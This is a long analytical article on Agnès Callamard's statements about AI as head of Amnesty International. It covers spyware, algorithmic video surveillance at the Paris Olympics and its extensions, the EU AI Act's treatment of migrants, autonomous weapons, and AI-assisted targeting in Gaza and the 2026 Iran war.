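# Agnès Callamard's public statements on artificial intelligence as Secretary General of Amnesty International

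## Who Callamard is and how she speaks about AI

Agnès Callamard, the Secretary General of the human rights organisation Amnesty International, argues that governments are letting artificial intelligence (AI) spread through policing, war and online media without enforceable rules. She treats the technology more as something that worsens existing dangers, such as discrimination, surveillance, propaganda and unlawful killing, than as a new kind of danger. She calls for laws to regulate AI, including bans on some uses.

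Callamard is French, trained as a political scientist, and worked on free expression and killings by states before she turned to AI. She first joined Amnesty in 1998 and, according to the World Economic Forum's speaker biography, *Agnes Callamard*, served as chief of staff to then Secretary General Pierre Sané. From 2004 she ran ARTICLE 19, a free expression group named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2013 she became director of the Global Freedom of Expression project at Columbia University. She was UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who investigates killings outside the law, from 2016 to 2021, according to SXSW London's speaker page, *Agnès Callamard*. In that post she led the inquiry into the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi and found the American drone strike on the Iranian general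 Qasem Soleimani unlawful. She had therefore worked on whether a state may kill a chosen person from a distance, and who is accountable for it, before she spoke about AI in weapons.

Callamard returned to Amnesty as Secretary General in March 2021. The Secretary General heads the International Secretariat, sets the organisation's direction and is its chief spokesperson, so it is sometimes hard to separate her opinions from Amnesty's.

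### Spyware before AI

AI was not one of Callamard's top priorities at first. In September 2021, five months into the job, she addressed the Global Assembly, which adopts Amnesty's strategy. Callamard (2021) listed AI among the themes of the new strategic framework, along with climate, women's rights, inequality and the obligations of large companies, but she chose four other fields for her own direct support: climate justice, racial justice, global finance and taxation, and the future of multilateral institutions.

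Her early campaigning on digital technology concerned spyware, which is software secretly installed on a phone or computer to monitor its owner. On 25 May 2022, during the World Economic Forum at Davos, she joined Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch, Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office and Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now at a press conference outside the congress centre. Access Now's *Human rights leaders at Davos* (2022) sets out their joint call for a moratorium limiting the sale, transfer and use of abusive spyware until international law protected people's rights.

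The coalition argued that private firms secretly build intrusive tools and sell them to governments, which use them to silence critics. Amazon had already removed the spyware maker NSO Group from its infrastructure, and WhatsApp and Apple were suing the company. The coalition welcomed these steps but placed the main duty on states, because only states can impose sanctions, control exports and oversee their own surveillance. This was a group statement, so it records a position Callamard publicly endorsed rather than her own wording.

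She makes much the same argument about AI. In Amnesty's April 2024 annual report, she named AI, facial recognition and spyware as technologies that can become "pernicious enablers" of rights violations when they spread unregulated. In the same passage, quoted in Notícias ao Minuto's *AI*, a Portuguese news report, she also attacks an anti-regulation lobby funded by Big Tech. She has continued to address the older subject too, and the Paris Peace Forum's *Agnès Callamard* lists her on a round table about "cyber mercenaries".

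### Whose words they are

Amnesty publishes a great deal on AI, much of it written by people other than Callamard. The clearest example is a reply to a one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023, in which more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Al Jazeera published the reply in June, and Amnesty reposted it. Amnesty International's *Global* carries the names of Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman, two staff members who work on technology, but not Callamard's.

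Campbell and Kleinman saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement because the people warning of the end of civilisation were building the technology and also had the power to make it benefit people. They did not dispute that the risk was real. They asked companies to look for harms from their products straight away and to involve marginalised communities in product design, and they asked human rights groups to build their own expertise. As a warning, they cited Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, a harm that hardly anyone foresaw when social media were new. Most of this is an appeal to companies to act before any regulation exists. Crediting it to Callamard would misrepresent her emphasis, since she usually starts from what governments must do.

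Other people also speak for Amnesty on AI. Damini Satija, who directs its technology programme, made the statement in Amnesty International's *France AI Action Summit must center enforceable regulation to AI driven harms* (2025) before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher, spoke for Amnesty International (2025) the same month, when Google lifted its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026), a briefing on AI that generates text and images, is also an institutional document.

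The statements that carry Callamard's name vary in how much of her own thinking they show. Signed op-eds give her the most room to argue. Her main op-ed on AI, published by Al Jazeera in March 2023, opposed French plans for AI surveillance at the Paris Olympics. Amnesty International (2026) cites it in a footnote to a UN submission on AI-assisted surveillance. She does not seem to have published a later op-ed wholly about AI in English, French or Spanish.

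In spring 2023, Callamard sent an open letter to the members of the European Parliament in charge of the EU's AI law. She asked them to prohibit AI systems incompatible with the rights of migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, according to EDRi's *The EU must respect human rights of migrants in the AI Act* (2023). Such demands normally come out of an organisation's policy work, so the letter is better evidence of what Amnesty had agreed than of how she reached the view.

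Press statements are shorter, and press offices commonly draft them for the head of an organisation to approve. Some of hers read as though they were written that way. In Amnesty International's *Davos* (2025), she uses the phrase "nothing intelligent about" three times in quick succession, playing on the World Economic Forum's theme, the "Intelligent Age". The statement shows what she is willing to say in public but contains little reasoning to examine.

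Callamard's prefaces to Amnesty's annual report are closer to essays, and news coverage can easily confuse what she wrote in them with what Amnesty's researchers found. In its release for the April 2024 report, Amnesty International (2024) attributed the warning that AI risked "supercharging" violations to the organisation and quoted her separately. For the 2026 report, Common Dreams (2026) covered her opening text, in which she accused Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu of pushing a "predatory alternative world order", whereas CADE's *Amnesty International report points to growing role of AI and platforms* summarised the findings on surveillance systems and online platforms.

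In *Everyone deserves the right to reliable information*, an interview with the Swiss media organisation Fondation Hirondelle, Callamard declined to support a new human right to reliable information. She said governments have produced so much propaganda that nobody should trust them to certify what is reliable, and that they could not check billions of items a day in any case. In her view, individuals have to judge for themselves, and the state's job is to make sure that platforms do not push unlawful content at them. Her answer reflects her years defending free expression and shows a limit to her support for regulation that is not apparent in the press statements.

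Callamard cites poorly sourced figures in some of her spoken remarks. In the same interview she said that "numerous studies" find 40 times more violent, sexist, racist and discriminatory content on platforms than information based on human rights values, but she named none. At a public lecture in October 2025 she predicted that automation and AI could remove about 30 per cent of white-collar jobs in the G8 countries within a decade. The University of Auckland's *'The rule of law is under attack'* (2025) attributes the figure only to "reliable sources". Neither figure should carry much weight without the study behind it.

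### Main statements, 2021 to 2026

- September 2021: speech to Amnesty's Global Assembly, with AI among the organisation's strategic themes.
- 25 May 2022: press conference on spyware at Davos.
- February 2023: press statement on autonomous weapons, Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023).
- 10 March 2023: op-ed at Al Jazeera on AI surveillance at the Paris Olympics.
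- May 2023: open letter on migrants' rights in the EU's AI Act.
- April 2024: annual report, with her warning about AI, facial recognition and spyware.
- September 2024: interview with the Spanish daily *El Periódico*, in which she called the approach of machines that kill without human intervention terrifying.
- Late 2024: panel on AI in war at the Web Summit in Lisbon with Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, which came out in January 2025 as a 53-minute podcast, Intelligence Squared's *How AI is Changing Warfare* (2025).
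- January 2025: press statement before Davos on technology companies and machines that decide to kill.
- July 2025: interview with Fondation Hirondelle on platforms and their algorithms.
- 21 October 2025: lecture in Auckland, with remarks on jobs and on the failure to regulate big technology companies.
- April 2026: opening text of the annual report, in a volume that also covers digital surveillance and platforms.

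### The law behind the demands

Callamard's statements rely on a few legal ideas that she seldom explains. Human rights law mainly binds states. A state must ensure that its own officials respect rights, and it must protect people from abuse by others, including companies. If a landlord's face-recognition lock keeps failing for tenants of one ethnic group, a state that lets this continue neglects its duty to protect them.

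She applied this duty to algorithms in the Hirondelle interview. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. Callamard concluded that an algorithm promoting such content would itself violate the article. This is slightly imprecise, because the covenant binds states, not software or the firms that write it. It is safer to say that a state breaches Article 20 if its law permits the incitement, whether a person or an algorithm spreads it.

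Most rights allow some limits. A government may restrict privacy or assembly if the measure is necessary and proportionate, meaning that a legitimate aim requires it and it does no more harm than that aim justifies. Police who read one murder suspect's messages under a judge's warrant will often meet this test, but police who copy people's phones because they went to a demonstration will not. Amnesty International has documented the use of commercial forensic tools to take data from protesters' phones.

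Companies have a lighter obligation, which is a responsibility to respect rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the Human Rights Council in 2011. They meet it through human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and accounting for the harm their business may do. A firm about to release an image generator, for example, would test whether users can make sexual pictures of real people with it, publish the result, fix the fault and compensate anyone it had already harmed. Because the principles are not a treaty, a company that ignores them breaks the law only if a state has written them into its statutes.

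Callamard and Amnesty therefore emphasise binding regulation, meaning rules that a state or court can enforce. The standard example of the alternative, self-governance, is Google, which had written its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. When it reversed that ban in 2025, no court could hold it to the promise. Self-governance is faster, since a company can adopt a rule the week a product appears, while a parliament may need years. A binding law can also be weak. *L'appel d'une centaine d'ONG* (Le Monde, 2025), from about one hundred organisations including Amnesty, calls the EU's AI law very imperfect on surveillance and predictive policing and points out that it stops at the Union's borders.

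### Extinction and loss of control

Callamard has made no known statement on whether AI could wipe out humanity or whether AI systems might escape the control of the people who run them. The closest is a sentence, preserved in French, from her 2021 speech to the assembly. She said that the latest industrial revolution centres on information technologies, that people do not yet understand it, let alone master it, and that it could even transform what it means to be "human".

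An English version of that sentence now appears on Amnesty International's web page *The 2048 Commission*, about a body she founded to rethink global governance. In this version, the revolution centres on artificial intelligence and is one "we do not seem to fully understand, much less control". The page is unsigned. Some of its other phrasing appears in Amnesty International (2024), a submission on the UN's Pact for the Future, so the commission and the rest of the organisation evidently share text. The earliest known form of the sentence is hers, but someone else may have changed information technologies to AI.

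Researchers who worry about loss of control usually mean a system that pursues goals its operators did not choose and resists correction. Callamard's sentence describes a vaguer problem, a society that does not understand its own inventions. Where she is more specific, she attributes the danger to people. In her January 2025 statement, she blames those who let technology companies run amok and those who allow machines to decide to kill.

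Amnesty as an organisation has gone further, but its position should not be attributed to her. The 2025 text in Le Monde calls concentrating solely on possible future existential risks "un leurre", a decoy. Mental Health Europe's *Call from a hundred NGOs* (2025) traces that text to an initiative by Amnesty's French section and three other groups. The English version in European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) calls the risks themselves "a distraction", which leaves much less room than the French wording for taking both present and future harms seriously.

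Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has since directly addressed the question of extinction. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*, reported his call for urgent global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI. People who work in human rights can evidently discuss the subject, so Callamard's silence on it probably reflects her priorities or what interviewers have asked her.

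## AI cameras at the Paris Olympics and the EU's AI Act

In early 2023 the French government asked parliament to legalise algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. The software analyses camera footage and alerts an operator when it detects a chosen event. The Senate approved the bill in January, and the National Assembly, the lower house, debated it in March. Amnesty believed the bill would be the first law in France or the European Union to permit large-scale use of such software.

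The government said it needed help with crowds running into the millions, according to AFP's *French MPs fight over AI-assisted Olympics surveillance* (2023). The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Staff set up the software for each camera in advance, for example by marking an area that nobody should enter. If someone enters it, the software alerts an operator, who looks at the image and decides what to do.

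Article 10 of the law, which took effect in May 2023, allowed this analysis on footage from fixed cameras and drones, but only to secure sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances put them at particular risk. In the Assemblée nationale, deputies from the governing party's group defended the text as an experiment that had defined purposes and excluded all processing of biometric data (data on bodily features such as the face).

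The bill first set the experiment's end date at 30 June 2025. The committee examining the bill moved it to 31 December 2024 by adopting *Amendement no CL443* (Vuilletet, 2023), and the final law set it at 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

### Callamard's case against the cameras

Callamard opposed the bill in her Al Jazeera op-ed of 10 March 2023 and in a press statement the same month, Amnesty International's *France* (2023). In the statement she accepted that the Games needed security, but said lawmakers had "failed to prove" that the measure was necessary and proportionate. She objected most to its "blanket" use. To find one person in a forbidden area, the software has to analyse everyone the camera films, so it would monitor millions of people under no suspicion on their way to a stadium. She called this a "complete violation" of the right to privacy.

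She also asked who would decide what counted as "suspicious" or "abnormal" behaviour. She argued that officials with that power could discourage protest and worsen discrimination against communities the police already target. *AI-driven Mass Surveillance at 2024 Olympics* (2024), an analysis hosted by Manchester Metropolitan University, raises the same concern about protest when it considers the rights to expression and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights. People who know that software may flag them can change how they act and whom they meet. The analysis adds that authorities might rely on surveillance to cancel a protest without a good reason.

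The government partly answered her question in August 2023, when it issued a decree listing eight events the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles moving in the wrong direction
- entry into a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- sudden crowd movements
- dangerously dense crowds
- fires

This is much narrower than a general search for abnormal behaviour. But a government can amend a decree without a vote in parliament, so the list offers less protection than it would in the law itself.

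Her argument about racism fits the French bill less well. She said the technologies "amplify racist policing" and that facial recognition in particular endangers migrants and Black and Brown people. Amnesty supported this with its research on New York, where it had documented thousands of cameras capable of facial recognition, many in communities of colour. The French law, however, banned facial recognition. Police could still discriminate by placing cameras in certain neighbourhoods or responding differently to the same alert, but the New York research is not evidence that they would do so in France.

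Supporters of the law also argued that it brought an existing practice under control, which Callamard does not address in her statement. The Sénat noted in a review that transport operators and local authorities were already using such software, and that its legality was uncertain. This is a fair point about safeguards, but it helps her opponents less than it seems to, because people can ask a court to stop a practice of doubtful legality and have a much harder time once parliament has authorised it.

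The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld article 10 in May 2023. The ruling weakens her claim of a "complete violation" but does not settle the question, because the Conseil does not test laws against the human rights treaties on which Amnesty relies.

### How well the software worked

In January 2025, the Comité d'évaluation, an official committee set up by the law, provided evidence on whether the AI cameras were needed. Its report, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers their use by the Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes. Most of its evidence concerns software from one company, Wintics.

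The committee judged the software's performance broadly satisfactory for detecting entry into forbidden areas, direction of movement and crowd density. Results were uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. The software did very badly at detecting fires and people who had fallen. Even where detection worked, it led to very few interventions.

The committee described the software's operational value as limited but real. The software was less useful where many police officers were already present, and less useful during the Olympics than at other times. This supports Callamard's doubts about necessity, because the government gave the Games as its reason for the law.

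These results are limited because the trial was short and the committee had trouble measuring false negatives, the events the software missed. Counting them would require people to watch all the footage the software had analysed. Some failures may also have come from rushed preparation. In a debate at the Assemblée nationale in December 2025, a deputy who wanted the trial to continue said time pressure had affected the choice of systems and their settings.

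The committee disagreed with Callamard on civil liberties, concluding that the system, as it stood, did not infringe public freedoms in its design or use. But it found that the public was poorly informed, which gives some support to her complaint that people would be watched "unknowingly". It left politicians to decide whether to end the trial, extend it or make it permanent.

### Did the experiment become permanent?

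In the press statement, Amnesty said it feared the bill would expand police powers "permanently" and recalled that numerous security measures from the 2012 London Olympics had stayed in place. This warning is in Amnesty's own text, not in the quotes from Callamard. After the Assemblée approved the plan, Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI regulation, repeated the warning in Amnesty's *Mass surveillance at 2024 Olympics is an 'all-out assault' on human rights*.

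Before the trial expired, the government tried to extend it to 31 December 2027 by amending a bill on transport security through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 237 (Rect)*. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the addition on 24 April 2025 because it was not even indirectly linked to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Conseil. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, not the merits of the cameras. By then the trial had already expired, and France had no law authorising it for at least ten months.

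Parliament revived it through a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The final text, which the Sénat adopted on 5 February 2026, again set the end date at 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games. The deputy who spoke in December 2025 acknowledged the mismatch and argued that France should use the time to test the technology properly. This is a coherent reason for an early trial, but with that end date the government would need another extension to use the cameras at the Games.

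The same text added training on civil liberties for the staff who use the software and required a committee with an independent chair to produce a new evaluation by 30 September 2027. It did not change the ban on facial recognition.

In July 2026, without waiting for that evaluation, Parliament adopted a broad public order law known as RIPOST, which extends the trial to 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

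The law also widens where the cameras can operate. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that police may now use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. Each authorisation can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, concludes that surveillance could become almost permanent in practice. The law's wording supports this, because a permanently exposed building will always qualify for renewal. The number of places affected depends on a ministerial list that was still unpublished in September 2026.

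In its amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the government argued that the purposes were still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. The amendment also proposed to cover political events such as international summits. Summits often attract protests, so using the cameras there would be much closer to the situation Callamard had worried about in 2023 than using them at a football match or a concert.

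Amnesty was right that the experiment would outlast the Paris Games and grow. As of late 2026, it is still legally temporary, but parliament keeps renewing it, and the next decision on renewal is due in 2030. Parliament has refused at least one expansion, when a joint committee of the two houses dropped a proposal to legalise similar software in supermarkets.

### Migrants and the AI Act

While France debated its cameras, the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Amnesty International's *Open letter to the Rapporteurs on the EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2023) is Callamard's letter on migrants' rights, dated 26 April 2023. Its main recipients were Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. EDRi republished the letter on 17 May.

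The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as "high-risk", which remain legal if developers and users meet requirements on matters such as testing, data quality and human oversight. Parliament was willing to add more migration systems to the high-risk list. Callamard argued that this was not enough for systems that were incompatible with human rights no matter how carefully they were run. She asked for four bans, and the Act adopted in 2024 contains none of them in full.

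| What Callamard wanted to ban | What the adopted Act does |
|---|---|
| Automated risk assessment and profiling of people on the move | Classes it as high-risk |
| Predictive systems used to stop migration | Neither bans forecasts of migration flows nor lists them as high-risk |
| AI lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders | Classes them as high-risk; bans emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions |
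| Remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities | Bans some police use in public spaces, but not border control |

She objected that risk assessment discriminates even when officials leave out sensitive information. A traveller's meal choice, for instance, can reveal religion or a health condition. She also cited an American tool that was set to recommend immigration detention in every case. The Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime, but border authorities may still use AI to assess whether someone poses a security risk or might migrate irregularly.

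Callamard did not object to governments forecasting migrant arrivals so they could prepare housing and staff. She was concerned that border forces would use the same forecasts to stop people before they could claim asylum, or put them at risk of being returned to a country where they would be in danger. A ban on this second use would have been difficult to write, since the software may be identical in both cases and only the government's response differs. The Act's high-risk list omits these forecasts, so she achieved less on this demand than on her others.

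She had a stronger scientific argument against emotion recognition. Facial expressions vary between cultures, some disabled people's expressions are easily misread, and researchers dispute whether the tools can detect emotions or lies. If they cannot, human oversight does little good because the official is reviewing a meaningless result. EU lawmakers accepted enough of this reasoning to ban the technology in workplaces and schools, but they still allowed it at borders, where people have far less power to refuse.

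Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by features such as the face. Callamard wanted to ban its use, both live and on recorded footage, and to ban exports of the technology. The Act bans live use by police in publicly accessible spaces, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. The explanatory recitals at the start of the Act exclude border control from the definition of a publicly accessible space. The Act classifies identification from recordings as high-risk but allows it, and does not ban exports.

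The Act also gives border and police authorities lighter transparency duties, as they register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Under the Act as adopted, AI in the EU's large migration databases that was in service before August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for border systems until as late as December 2027.

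Callamard complained in her letter that the draft gave people on the move less protection than European citizens, and the exclusion of border control supports her complaint. However, police may also use high-risk systems such as AI lie detectors on citizens, so migrants are not the only people exposed to them.

The Act did not stop the French cameras either. Its ban covers systems that identify people from their bodies, whereas the French software is only allowed to detect events. Callamard warned in her March 2023 statement that France's plan could "warp" the AI Act. The gap she feared exists, but it predates the French bill. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 already limited the ban on police use to live biometric identification and contained exceptions.

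## Autonomous weapons and AI in war

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone might search an area, classify a vehicle as a tank and fire at it without an operator's approval. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, but a person formally decides whether to strike. An officer might see a list of buildings with scores and approve or reject each one.

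Callamard's best-known statement on AI in war is about autonomous weapons, but most of what is known about AI in Gaza and Iran involves decision-support systems, such as software that recommends targets to an officer. A ban on weapons that fire without human approval would not cover such software, and arguments against autonomous weapons do not necessarily apply to it.

### The February 2023 statement

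In February 2023, more than 30 countries at a regional conference in San José, Costa Rica, signed a communiqué calling for international law to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Callamard welcomed it in a press statement from Amnesty International, a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

She said these weapons cannot analyse the intentions behind people's actions. Soldiers often have to judge intentions, such as whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking it or fleeing from someone else. She also said the weapons cannot make complex decisions about distinction and proportionality. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality in the law of war differs from the human rights test of the same name. It allows an attack that will kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with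 the military advantage.

Callamard added that machines cannot determine whether an attack is necessary and might not recognise an attempt to surrender. All these claims are about what machines can do, so better systems might make some of them untrue. A camera can capture raised hands or a white flag, and AI has become much better at interpreting images since early 2023. Callamard offered no test results to support "cannot". A safer claim would have been that nobody had shown these weapons could do such things reliably.

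Proportionality is harder to automate. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but there is no agreed way to weigh a destroyed command post against the lives of five civilians, so someone has to decide how many deaths the target is worth. If engineers train the system on an army's past decisions, it will reproduce that army's choices, including the bad ones.

Callamard's claim that a machine cannot refuse an illegal order concerns both what machines can do and who controls them. Engineers could program a weapon to block attacks on hospitals, but the government giving the order would usually control the program too. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd is a check on the government because it does not have the same control over the soldier's conscience.

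She also objected that machines would make life and death decisions "without empathy or compassion". Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that machines also lack the fear, anger and desire for revenge that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. This is a good reply if the question is whether soldiers or machines kill fewer civilians, but it does not answer the objection that a machine should never make the decision, however accurate it is. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made that objection more directly in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), calling it a "moral red line" and not something "you can fix with better technology".

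Callamard does not separate her claims about what autonomous weapons can do from her moral objection to them. If a weapon proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, most of those claims would fail. The moral objection would remain, but anyone who held it would have to accept that refusing the weapon might mean more civilian deaths.

### Red lines and the stalled convention

Callamard called for "legal red lines" around the production and use of autonomous weapons, to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Such control requires a person to understand each use of force and be able to direct and stop it. She did not say which weapons should be illegal. Campaigners generally want to ban some and regulate the rest, a two-tier approach that CIVICUS's *Killer robots* describes.

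Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has been more specific about the bans. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wants to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people and systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a rule could still allow a ship's automatic defences to shoot down an incoming missile, since the target is an object and a person may have no time to react.

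The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, was the obvious place to negotiate. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The treaty's previous review conference had failed after eight years of talks, notably because of Russian and American opposition, as Amnesty International's *Geneva* reported at the time. Callamard therefore welcomed the Costa Rica group's decision to work in "alternative forums".

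Governments have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before, including the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But states that dislike such a treaty can stay out of it, as the United States and Russia did with both. A treaty without them could still make a weapon less acceptable and discourage other countries from buying it, though it would not bind the armies most likely to build it.

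The UN General Assembly became one such forum. In May 2025 it held its first meeting on autonomous weapons, attended by officials from 96 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The Assembly can vote, so one state cannot stop it from starting a process, but any treaty would bind only the states that ratify it.

### The link to her work on drones

Callamard argued against the American drone strike on Soleimani in a 2020 report to the Human Rights Council on armed drones and targeted killings. The United States had defended the strike by saying he was planning attacks. She concluded that it had not provided enough evidence of an ongoing or imminent attack to justify the strike, and she called for stricter regulation of armed drones.

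People flew that drone and chose its target, so the case suggests that human control is a minimum requirement and does not make a killing lawful by itself. It is not evidence that autonomous weapons would do worse. The case also helps explain why she gives so much weight to intentions and accountability. An investigator can ask officials what they believed about Soleimani and why. If a machine had picked him out, perhaps nobody would have held a belief about him, although somebody would still have decided to deploy the machine.

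### Precision, existing law and human approval

Military supporters of AI argue that it makes attacks faster and more accurate. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) lists possible benefits such as combining information from many sources and giving commanders a better picture of events. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, far more than people could watch. Better information could save civilians if an army used it to check its targets.

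But accuracy in this argument can mean either that a missile hits the building its operators chose or that the targeting process picked a lawful target. If the process picks the wrong building, a more accurate missile can make that mistake more deadly.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, reports that some governments also consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. They are partly right, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply whatever weapon an army uses. Hinds herself told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force. However, no treaty specifies how much a person must know about a target before approving it, or how long a weapon may operate alone. Each army largely decides this for itself, and a court may never see how.

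Defenders of decision-support systems usually say that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Iran war, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Israeli army has described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" who identify targets.

Amnesty International and its co-signatories reject this defence in their *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). They argue that when software produces targets quickly enough, human review risks becoming a "rubber stamp". If an office that used to examine ten targets a day starts to receive five hundred, each target gets less attention unless the office hires many more analysts. The analysts also see the software's conclusion before they form their own, and may lack the information to contradict it.

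The main example is Gaza, where algorithmic target lists held up to 37,000 names, according to CIVICUS. An Israeli intelligence officer told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target and had added nothing except a stamp of approval. If his account is typical, a person was formally in charge but exercised almost no judgement. However, the officer was anonymous, and the army disputed this description of its procedures.

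Speed alone doesn't show that human approval is a formality. Bot Mutiny repeats a media report that the US military aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer would have 3.6 seconds for each, but a hundred officers working in parallel would have six minutes. An outsider would also need to know how many reviewers there are, what they see and how often they reject a target, which armies rarely publish.

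### AI in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, about one every minute and a half. On 11 March, Cooper confirmed that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He did not name the tools but said they had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

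News reports have identified two of these AI tools. One is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers identify targets and pass them up the chain of command for approval. The other is Anthropic's language model, Claude, which NBC found was playing a role in the attacks. Chatham House cautioned in late March that it was unclear how, and how much, American forces were using Maven and other AI tools. According to Amnesty International's American section, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets.

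AI helped American forces process information during the war, but it is not publicly known whether it chose, ranked or checked any particular target. The number of strikes does not settle the question, because the US could have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Iranian authorities said 168 people died, most of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

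On 9 March, Callamard discussed the strike in Democracy Now!'s *Iran Picks New Supreme Leader; Toxic Black Rain Falls*. She said there was "little question" that the United States had targeted the school, and that Amnesty's investigation so far pointed to the same conclusion. She called the attack an absolute violation of international law and agreed that it should be independently investigated as a war crime. Her remarks on the strike addressed American responsibility and the protection of civilians, and did not mention AI.

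She also said that 150 children had died. By then, the Iranian judiciary had announced that at least 110 schoolchildren had died. Amnesty reported a week later that it could not independently confirm the death toll. Iran had cut off the internet, and researchers could not visit the site.

*Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) presents Amnesty International's detailed findings, based on satellite images, videos and interviews with two people who had spoken to sources with direct knowledge of the attack. The school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. By 2016, walls separated the two, and the school had its own gates. Later images showed a painted playground and people outside the entrances on school days.

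The strike hit the school along with 12 structures in the compound. A video showed what was very likely an American Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound, but the researchers could not verify that the same type of missile had hit the school. In the accompanying press release, Amnesty International went slightly further and said a Tomahawk was "likely used for the attack". Amnesty concluded that the United States had violated its duty to take all feasible precautions. It also criticised Iran for putting a school beside a military compound.

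Amnesty found no evidence either way on whether AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Its researchers said only that parties to the conflict must keep meaningful human control when they use AI to plan and carry out attacks. Amnesty's press release warned that AI would "magnify the risk of such failures", but this was a prediction, not a finding about Minab. Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law* (2026) reported that Amnesty asked for the American inquiry to examine how AI might have contributed to the intelligence, the choice of targets and the precautions, and to publish its results. The spokesperson quoted in Amnesty International (2026) was Erika Guevara-Rosas, a senior director, not Callamard.

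The best available explanation for the Minab school strike is old data. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that a preliminary American military investigation had attributed the strike to outdated information. In July, CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

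An error like this can happen without AI, but AI could make it worse or help catch it. Software that relies on an outdated database entry can pass the mistake to a commander faster. By comparing new satellite images with old ones, software might also detect the walls and the playground, as Amnesty's researchers did. The people in charge would still have to act on the warning, and CNN's account suggests that in this case they did not.

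The explanation also matters for Callamard's demand for a war crimes investigation. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that whether a targeting error is a war crime depends heavily on the circumstances. If officers sincerely believed they were attacking a military building, it would be harder to prove that they meant to attack a school. Evidence that they had ignored warnings would weaken that defence. Failing to take precautions can break the law in either case.

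### Amnesty's joint statement of June 2026

On 16 June, Amnesty published the joint statement with other organisations and individuals. The text does not name Callamard, so it is best read as Amnesty's position. The signatories want states to stop using AI tools, including large language models, for military targeting. They also ask states not to sell or export AI systems for this purpose, and technology companies not to supply them.

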